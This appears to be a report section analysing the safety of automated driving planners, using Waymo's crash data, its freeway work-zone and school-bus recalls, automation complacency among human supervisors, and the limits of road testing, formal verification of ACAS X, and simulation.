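When a planner performs well, its operator adds cars, cities and faster roads, and any human supervisors tend to watch it less closely. The extra driving creates more hazardous situations, and weaker supervision makes each one more likely to end in harm.

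### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets, which amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused, and injuries to anyone inside or outside the robotaxi.

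The human crash rate comes from police crash records and state estimates of how far people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. Crash rates vary between districts, so Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also adds unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police. Robotaxi companies have to report every injury crash, so without this step human drivers would look safer than they are in the comparison.

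The conclusion holds without these adjustments. If we drop the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. San Francisco accounts for 59% of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars supposedly avoided, because the human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix. If that benchmark were twice the true rate, the overall reduction would be 76%. With both changes, it would still be 64%.

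Other limits are harder to quantify. Waymo counts a crash only if its own car made contact with something, which matches how police records treat human drivers. If a robotaxi swerved and made two other cars collide, that crash wouldn't be counted. The cars also drive empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. That probably explains little of the drop in injuries, since crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board.

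The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its robotaxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The age of the cars therefore makes little difference. A similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers isn't possible yet, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

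### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead used the crash reports that self-driving companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Those reports included trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park, so the researchers kept only the 22% of crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared these with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas and years.

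Between 2021 and 2024, driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate for injury crashes alone was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The table compares the two studies.

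| City | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles: human benchmark | Difference, injury crashes (Waymo's figures) | Difference, police-reportable crashes (independent study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
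| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not studied |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

The Austin result in the last column means little, because Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024. The police-reportable figure for San Francisco includes crashes that only damaged vehicles, and it covers earlier years. Waymo's weighting towards busy districts, where crashes are more frequent, may also raise its human benchmark. A robotaxi in San Francisco is therefore somewhere between 35% and 90% safer, depending on the kind of crash and on which human drivers are in the comparison.

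Deciding what a reasonable person would report takes judgement, but the researchers would have had to overlook about 140 reportable Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they found, for the two overall rates to be equal. The method may even be biased against Waymo, because about half of all human crashes go unreported, including some that a reasonable person would have reported.

Neither study shows how much of this comes from better planning. Both compare human drivers with a whole system that has lidar, is never impaired by alcohol, is designed to keep to the speed limit and can get advice from remote staff. Isolating the planner's effect would require comparing a stronger version with a weaker one in the same cars on the same streets. Waymo combines its software releases into one figure because splitting the miles by release would leave fewer crashes in each group and make differences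 harder to detect.

A running total also hides recent changes. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million miles, at 220 million in March 2026, and at 271 million. If the crash rate had doubled over the last 51 million miles, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only to about 79%.

The best hint of improvement over time comes from the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), which analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. A better planner would produce such a decline, though the fleet also moved into new areas during those years.

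### More cars in more places

The Times also reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. If the crash rate fell there too, the cars must have driven more than three times as far. Between April and June 2026, Waymo's cars drove about as far as they did in the four years that Teoh and colleagues studied. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the cars would have been in about 34 injury crashes in those three months.

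Waymo's robotaxis would cause a net increase in injury crashes only if more than 82% of their miles, including empty miles between passengers, were ones that nobody would otherwise have driven. The robotaxis have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so the total rises only if people would otherwise have driven less than 0.67 ÷ 3.77, or 18%, of the robotaxis' miles. That much extra driving is unlikely for a taxi service, so Waymo is probably right that its service won't cause a net increase in crashes on city streets. But Waymo is wrong to say that total driving would have to rise by more than 80%, because the threshold applies only to the robotaxis' own miles.

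But in November 2025 Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways as well as city streets, around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Later that month, California opened the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to its cars (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). By November 2026 Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas and had offered freeway trips in five of them (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

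A good record makes such expansion easier, but it wasn't the only reason Waymo moved onto freeways. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said the company had been aiming for them since 2009. Freeway access is also worth money. In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, describes airport trips, which depend on freeways, as "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock".

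Freeways are more dangerous than city streets in some ways, but they have no crossing traffic and few pedestrians. Waymo's safety record in cities is therefore a poor guide to how its cars would do on freeways. By Waymo's count, 63% of the injury crashes its cars avoided were collisions with vehicles at intersections, with pedestrians or with cyclists. The smallest reduction, 48%, was in rear-end crashes, which also happen on freeways. Waymo publishes no freeway comparison because its cars have driven too few freeway miles.

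Speed changes the other two factors in risk. With the braking and the 0.5 s delay assumed in the section on safety margins, a car needs 16 m to stop from 25 mph and 85 m from 65 mph. Collisions at higher speeds are also more severe, as Waymo's engineering director Pierre Kreitmann acknowledged when the freeway service began. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* adds that light braking is often enough to get out of a confusing situation at city speeds, while on a freeway even asking a remote operator for help is difficult because the answer takes time. During a hypothetical five-second wait, a car at 65 mph would travel 145 m.

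### Driving into road works

Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", and road works have been one of the hard parts. In 2026, Waymo reported 24 cases in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes or work zones.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving while it improves how the fleet learns of closures and responds to them |
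| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, recalls the software and resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo adjusts where its cars may drive |
| 9 November | 3 | California bans Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stops freeway service nationwide |

The spring cases come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), with which Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to software that failed to recognise the work zone, or "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

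If a car doesn't recognise the work zone, better sensing or training could correct the fault. If it recognises the zone but enters it to avoid something else, its objective has the wrong weights. When the objective penalises passing close to a slow lorry more than crossing a line of cones, driving between two cones is the best plan available under that objective, and a planner that searches more widely is more likely to find it. Waymo didn't report how many of the seven entries came from each fault.

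CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports passenger Elliot Slade's account of a drive in May. He said his car sped up as the lanes were merging, with construction signs, lights and police in the distance. Police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

The June software improved recognition of work zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. All the affected cars had it by 29 June, so the entries from October onwards happened with the remedy installed.

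The remedy didn't solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. If the fleet had driven twice as many freeway miles in the second period, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than half. But Waymo hasn't published the freeway mileage for either period, and part of the first was under restrictions, so we can't tell from the counts whether the remedy helped.

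The entries were also clustered, as 18 of the 24 appear to have happened on just four days (five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November). A human driver may correctly read a closure that the previous driver misread, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones until someone intervenes. As a fleet grows, one flaw can therefore put more cars in the same work zone on the same night. Waymo's confidence intervals for its crash rates treat crashes as independent events, which is reasonable for scattered city collisions but would be wrong for failures like these.

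Koopman has suggested that the planner itself is the cause. According to Clubic, he thinks Waymo's cars have had trouble with details such as a gap between two cones since the company moved to end-to-end AI, which can fail when something familiar appears in an unusual context. If he is right, a change that improved driving in general also introduced this weakness. But he is judging from outside the company, and the June filing doesn't identify which part of the software caused the errors.

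### The ban and the November recall

A different kind of freeway incident attracted more attention. On 6 November, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the robotaxi to make it slow down.

Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety", which it based on the cars repeatedly entering work zones with workers and equipment in them. The DMV noted that the latest entries came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. It will reconsider once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can handle work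 zones and emergency vehicles.

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still working on a final remedy at the time, so the cars were staying off freeways in the meantime.

Waymo told Reuters that none of the 11 autumn entries led to a collision or injury, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This is only mildly reassuring, because even if one entry in five ended in a collision, 11 entries would produce no collisions about 9% of the time.

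People who work on road safety disagree about how much weight such incidents deserve. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US Governors Highway Safety Association, responded to the July study by saying that regulators should judge these cars on data from millions of miles, not on "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. His argument works for city streets, where those data exist. On freeways, regulators would have to wait for crashes to happen before they had a reliable crash rate. Repeated entries into work zones give an earlier warning, and the DMV had good reason to use it.

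### Flood water and a police officer's signal

Two other recalls in 2026 involved cars that had the relevant information and still did the wrong thing.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

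That remedy shrinks the operating domain but doesn't correct the planner's mistake. It works only to the extent that Waymo can predict where streets will flood. CBS News reports that the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that its predictions weren't good enough.

The other recall followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports, from Waymo's filing, that an officer signalled the robotaxi to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

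A human driver would normally assume that the order to stop still applied. The software apparently gave it up when the officer disappeared from view, so the car acted on an accurate view of the junction and an incomplete memory of it. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and completed it on 6 November. (A software remedy isn't proof of a cure, and most of the school-bus violations that NHTSA is investigating came after Waymo had installed one.)

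### When supervisors stop watching

The robotaxis in those work zones had no driver who could take over. Most automated driving that the public can buy still requires one. In a Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches and must be ready to intervene at any moment. What matters for safety is how often the planner fails without the human catching it:

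uncaught failures per mile = planner failures per mile × share that the supervisor misses.

A better planner fails less often, but its driver may miss a larger share of the failures. Suppose a planner fails once every 100 miles and its driver misses 1% of the failures. One failure then goes uncaught every 10,000 miles. If an improved planner fails only once every 1,000 miles, but the driver has come to trust it and misses 20% of the failures, one goes uncaught every 5,000 miles, which is twice as often as before.

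The table extends this example with two more planners. All the figures are invented.

| Miles between planner failures | Share missed | Miles between uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100% (no supervisor) | 100,000 |

The worst case is a planner that still fails fairly often but works well enough that the driver pays less attention. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would see 120 failures from the first planner and 12 from the second. After a tenfold improvement, the car becomes less safe only if the share of failures the driver misses rises more than tenfold, here to above 10%. A hundredfold improvement can't make it less safe, because even a driver who missed every failure would miss only one every 10,000 miles.

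A rising miss rate doesn't always mean that the driver is paying less attention. Engineers tend to fix the easy failures first, such as slow drift out of a lane, and the sudden ones that remain are harder to catch. Suppose nine in ten of the original planner's failures were easy ones, of which the driver missed 0.5%, and the rest were sudden ones, of which the driver missed 5.5%. The average is 1%, as before. If the engineers eliminate every easy failure, the miss rate rises to 5.5% even though the driver is as attentive as before, and the car gets safer, with one uncaught failure every 18,000 miles. The bad result in the earlier example occurs only if the driver becomes less attentive.

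Psychologists call that loss automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simulated flight while an automatic system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, volunteers were much worse at detecting the system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, volunteers detected failures very efficiently in both cases.

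So the volunteers became complacent only when the machine was reliable and they had something else to do. This supports the mechanism in the example but not its numbers, since we can't get a motorway driver's miss rate from a 1993 flight simulation. It also suggests that having a phone to look at contributes a lot to a driver's complacency.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. According to EV Design & Manufacturing, the automated system struggled to identify her, didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car, and failed to make the right evasive manoeuvre. A test driver was behind the wheel to catch such errors, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for not guarding against automation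 complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one.

The crash shows that a trained supervisor whose only job was to watch could miss a fatal error, but not that a better planner makes this more likely. Uber's software had trouble with a person crossing a road, so it was not a highly capable system that had earned trust. A supervisor can become complacent with a mediocre planner if nothing has gone wrong for a while.

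Recent evidence on cars that the public can buy suggests the same thing but includes just as few numbers. In its July 2026 account of the Waymo study, IIHS warned that monotonous supervision can cause attention fatigue and that many drivers trust Level 2 systems too much. NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's self-driving technology after 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A miss rate can't be calculated from those reports, because failures that drivers corrected in time mostly go unreported.

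Waymo's data could help only if the company published more of them. A person was supervising the automation in 25 of the 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes in the study. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles but not its supervised miles, and companies have no obligation to report either. Without the supervised miles, outsiders can't calculate whether the supervisors made the cars safer, let alone whether they caught fewer errors as the software improved.

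Waymo's driverless service replaces the supervisor with remote staff, whom the car contacts when it needs more information about an unusual situation. They don't have to watch an uneventful road, so boredom is less of a danger. But the arrangement depends on the car recognising that it needs help. A robotaxi that hasn't recognised a work zone won't contact them, and neither will one that detects a clear junction where an officer was standing a moment ago. As part of the June remedy, Waymo gave its remote staff more ability to assist cars that had entered a freeway work zone, but by then a car travelling at 65 mph may already be among the workers.

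## What testing and formal proof can establish about a planner

Before a company removes the human supervisor, it needs good reasons to think its planner is safe. It can look for them in road tests, simulation and mathematical proof.

A proof establishes that a planner meets a written requirement in a mathematical model of the world. Engineers call this verification. Validation checks whether the requirement is the right one and whether the model matches the real world. For example, engineers might prove that a car never drives on while its software detects a school bus with flashing lights. Even a flawless proof of this would not help if the software missed the lights.

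### Counting miles without a death

Driving on real roads tests the planner and the engineers' assumptions together, but deaths are so rare that the test takes a long time. If a fleet causes r deaths per mile and the deaths are independent, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its death rate is below about 3 ÷ n per mile.

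The US traffic death rate was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). A fleet would have to drive 272 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. The required distance grows as the national rate falls. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which would require 303 million miles.

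Any death makes the test longer. The table uses the 2025 rate and a fleet that drives 3.9 million miles a week, as Waymo's did between April and June 2026.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one | Time | Miles needed to show a rate ten times lower | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 1.3 years | 2.7 billion | 13 years |
| 1 | 431 million | 2.1 years | 4.3 billion | 21 years |
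| 2 | 572 million | 2.8 years | 5.7 billion | 28 years |

Waymo's total of 271.3 million driverless miles is almost exactly the figure in the first row, but the crash rates on its data hub combine deaths with serious injuries, so they can't show whether the fleet passes. In that combined category, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes, while its human benchmark predicts about 58. Even allowing for chance, the expected number of crashes for Waymo's cars is unlikely to be above 7.8, so the benchmark would have to be more than seven times too high for the cars to be no better than human drivers on this measure.

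The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania are about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. If the death rate is 0.5 per 100 million miles on one type of road and 2.5 on another, a fleet needs 600 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than the first rate, and 120 million for the second.

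Empty cars also complicate the count, because driving without a rider doesn't test the danger to passengers. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Finally, the formula assumes that deaths are independent, but cars that share software can fail together, as they did in the freeway work zones. If one such failure killed ten people on average, n miles without one would put an upper limit of 3 ÷ n on the rate of failures, but 30 ÷ n on the rate of deaths.

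### When old miles count for new software

Developers replace a planner before it can drive 272 million miles. Waymo broadly deployed its 20 August 2025 driverless release in mid-September and replaced it between 5 and 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA says the fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so the release covered roughly 16 million miles in wide use. Human drivers would average 0.18 deaths over that distance. A release ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have had a 17% chance of causing none.

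Companies have to rely partly on miles driven by earlier versions of their vehicles. Philip Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that any change in equipment, software or operating area can make those miles a less reliable predictor of how the current version will perform.

How much a planner update weakens the evidence from miles driven by the old version depends on the change. Engineers can run recorded drives through both versions and look for places where they choose differently. The old miles remain reasonable evidence where the versions agree, but the new version needs its own evidence where they differ, and this kind of open-loop evaluation can't supply it. Even agreement on every recording doesn't cover situations that the old version never met.

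A change in safety shows up much sooner in frequent events than in deaths. Hubbard reports that Waymo had 201 collisions of any kind in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although the cars drove 18% further. At the earlier rate there would have been about 343, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the count includes even the slightest contact, so a drop in it doesn't establish that deaths fell too. A new fault may also cause no collisions for months.

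### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Aviation has relied on proof and simulation for longer, because mid-air collisions are too rare to learn from. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, basing them largely on estimates of the time until the two aircraft are closest. Its successor, ACAS X, is a planner in this report's sense, with an explicit world model and objective.

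Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe the design in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance*. The model gives the probability of each next state s′ if the system issues advice a in state s, allowing for pilots who respond late and aircraft that manoeuvre unpredictably. The objective assigns a large cost to a near mid-air collision, meaning a pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, and small costs to alerting the pilot or reversing earlier advice. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the lowest expected cost J of every state:

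J(s) = minimum over a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)].

The aircraft carries the results as a table and looks up the cheapest advice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.001 for an alert. Alerting now would leave a near-collision risk of 0.0001, for a total expected penalty of 0.0011. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.0005, since the system can still alert later, so it doesn't alert yet. A few seconds later, the expected penalty is 0.004 for waiting and 0.0013 for alerting, so the system alerts.

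In its developers' simulations, ACAS X had a lower collision risk than TCAS and alerted pilots less often. Both measures can improve because a fixed threshold like TCAS's alerts unnecessarily in some encounters and too late in others. Making TCAS more sensitive would reduce late alerts but add unnecessary ones. The comparison depends on the simulated encounters, though, and ACAS X's table is optimal only for the pilots and aircraft in its model.

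### Checking the advice by proof

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out the geometric conditions under which a given piece of advice is safe. They proved those conditions correct with a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion, and compared them with what ACAS X advised.

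A simple case shows what such a proof involves. Two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, 25 seconds apart, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 ft per minute (25 ft per second). If the pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft is about 460 ft higher when the two pass. If the pilot takes 20 seconds to respond, it is only 86 ft higher, which counts as a near collision. If the other aircraft starts the same climb at the same moment, the two are still at the same height when they meet.

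A theorem about this advice therefore has to state how quickly the pilot responds and what the other aircraft does. Under their assumptions, Jeannin and colleagues found cases in which the version of ACAS X they examined gave advice that conflicted with their safety theorem. This was useful to the developers even though it didn't show how often such encounters happen, because simulations had sampled encounters according to their estimated likelihood, whereas a proof covers every encounter that fits its assumptions.

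The table for the drone version, ACAS Xu, took up more than 2 GB, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB. But a network can give strange advice for inputs between the ones tested.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked these networks in *Reluplex*. Each network has 300 hidden units that either pass on their input or output zero, which gives 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations to rule out. Their tool excluded most of these without trying them individually. It proved that the networks meet several requirements, such as not advising a turn when the other aircraft is far enough away. Another requirement was that if the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or report no conflict. The tool found an input for which the network did neither, and the tool ran out of time on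 a further requirement.

These requirements concern single outputs, but to prove that two aircraft never collide, engineers must follow every possible encounter through a series of outputs. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) did this for networks modelled on ACAS X in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They bounded the advice the network could give in each small region of states, then calculated everywhere the aircraft could go next. They proved some networks safe when the aircraft's movements were limited, and found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those limits.

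### How far proof reaches

Network size is one obstacle to formal proof. Katz and colleagues showed that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponentially more time as networks grow. Tools have improved a lot since then, and VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has included image networks with millions of parameters. But the tools there usually have to prove only something narrow, for example that tiny changes to one picture don't change its label, and proving this for a thousand pictures doesn't establish it for any others.

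Closed-loop proofs are even further behind. ARCH-COMP is a similar contest for whole control systems, and the controllers in its neural-network category typically have a few hundred units and guide machines with at most about a dozen state variables. By comparison, each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and the largest model in Waymo's scaling study had 118 million. Errors in the calculated region of states the system could reach accumulate from step to step, so after enough steps the tool may be unable to rule out a collision that could never happen.

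For a driverless car, writing a safety requirement may be harder than proving that the planner meets it. "No aircraft within 500 ft" concerns only positions, while "yield to the pedestrian" depends on what she intends to do and on whether the software has recognised her as a pedestrian. This is one reason designers prefer to verify a simple safety filter and leave the planner unproven.

### Searching for failures in simulation

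Simulation can test the whole planner, but ordinary simulation spends most of its time on uneventful driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at one junction in 100,000, and the car hits the pedestrian one time in 100. Engineers would have to simulate 10 million junctions, on average, to see one collision.

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and corrects for it afterwards. If the pedestrian steps out in half the runs, 10,000 runs produce about 50 collisions. Each counts for 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002 of a collision, because the simulator made stepping out that much more frequent than it really is. The estimate is then

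50 × 0.00002 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 10 million,

which is the right answer at a thousandth of the cost. But the correction is only as good as the assumed probability. If pedestrians really step out five times as often, the true risk is five times the estimate, however many runs the engineers add.

Other methods search for failures directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) describes one applied to ACAS X. The search algorithm controlled the random events in an encounter, such as how the aircraft moved, and looked for the most likely sequence that ended in a near collision. This method finds faults quickly, but it doesn't measure how often the system fails, and a search that finds nothing may have been too weak to find faults that exist.

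Neither method can find a failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce. For example, the old car in the section on safety margins hits the obstacle if its brakes are weaker than the value its planner uses. If the simulator uses the same value, no number of tests will reveal this failure.

Testing a planner in the same simulator it was trained in makes the results less reliable, because a strong planner can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, the planner may learn to cut in, and the test will record smooth, quick driving. Testing in a second simulator with different traffic, or comparing simulated near misses with those recorded on real roads, might expose the habit.

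### Waymo's school-bus remedy

US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's software had a feature that kept its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature did not conflict with the legal requirement until the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that release, the software could classify a Waymo car waiting for a stopped bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on.

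Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but that driving hadn't revealed the problem, because the feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. Waymo hasn't published whether the new predictions were better on average. Even predictions that were better on average could have triggered an old rule at the wrong moment.

According to Waymo's recall filing, the first known case of the fault was on 22 September, engineers found the cause in October, and after "successful validation" the company installed a remedy on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but no collisions. It said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

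The Austin school district disagreed, and wrote on 20 November that five violations had occurred since Waymo's announcement on 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the remedy, since some cars still had the old software until the 17th. Later cases are stronger evidence. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a 20th citation by 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

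The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) shows how a car could pass a school bus even without the original fault. In the January case, the empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus. The board's findings are preliminary, but on this account the car stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it the wrong answer.

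There were probably other causes from the beginning. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, and Austin's count starts in the first week of the August term. Both periods begin before the faulty release was in wide use. Waymo's filing describes an "increased" rate of violations in the autumn, which implies that some happened earlier. The validation may have shown that one fault was gone, but the law requires the car to stay stopped, whatever fault might make it move.

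A short trial couldn't have settled the matter either. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for four hours. Waymo brought two cars and described the session as data collection. Even if each car had met a bus every minute and made no mistakes, the 480 encounters would have shown only that the failure rate was below 3 ÷ 480, or 0.6%. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, and a 0.6% failure rate would mean six violations for every thousand encounters.

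On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. A query isn't a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

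The word "most" is also less informative than it seems. The year after the remedy contained nearly three times as many school weeks as the autumn before it, and the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled. If both periods had the same number of violations, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than two thirds.

Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. Waymo found the first case it traced to the fault through its own monitoring, and that case led to no citation.

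Unlike deaths, these violations are frequent enough to measure. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, Waymo would need 30,000 consecutive encounters without a violation. If it has 3,000 encounters a week, that would take ten weeks. If Waymo published the number of encounters and violations for each software release, outsiders could judge the remedy without waiting for a child to be hurt.

### Average safety and concentrated risk

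When asked about the school buses, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record. Koopman considers this kind of answer inadequate because an average can hide what he calls risk hot spots, which are patterns of incidents that share a feature.

Koopman asks readers to imagine that every American car becomes autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to argue that people would reject such a system even though it saves 30,000 lives. He concludes that reducing total deaths is only one of several conditions for acceptable safety, and that exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing another. The other conditions include not substantially increasing risk for any identifiable group, and obeying road rules unless there is a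 good reason to break them.

An average can also make a benefit seem to come from the planner when it comes from something else. Koopman and Widen cite an estimate that early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off. The feature still looked safe when their cars were compared with the average car, which had worse safety equipment.

The argument for judging by net harm is that the people saved are as real as the people harmed, even though nobody can name them. Kalra and Groves (2017), as summarised by Koopman and Widen, argue that society should deploy automated cars once they are about 10% safer than human drivers, because waiting for near-perfect cars means accepting avoidable deaths. Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can measure a 10% difference in deaths in the early years, and that the people who bear new risks may not be those who benefit.

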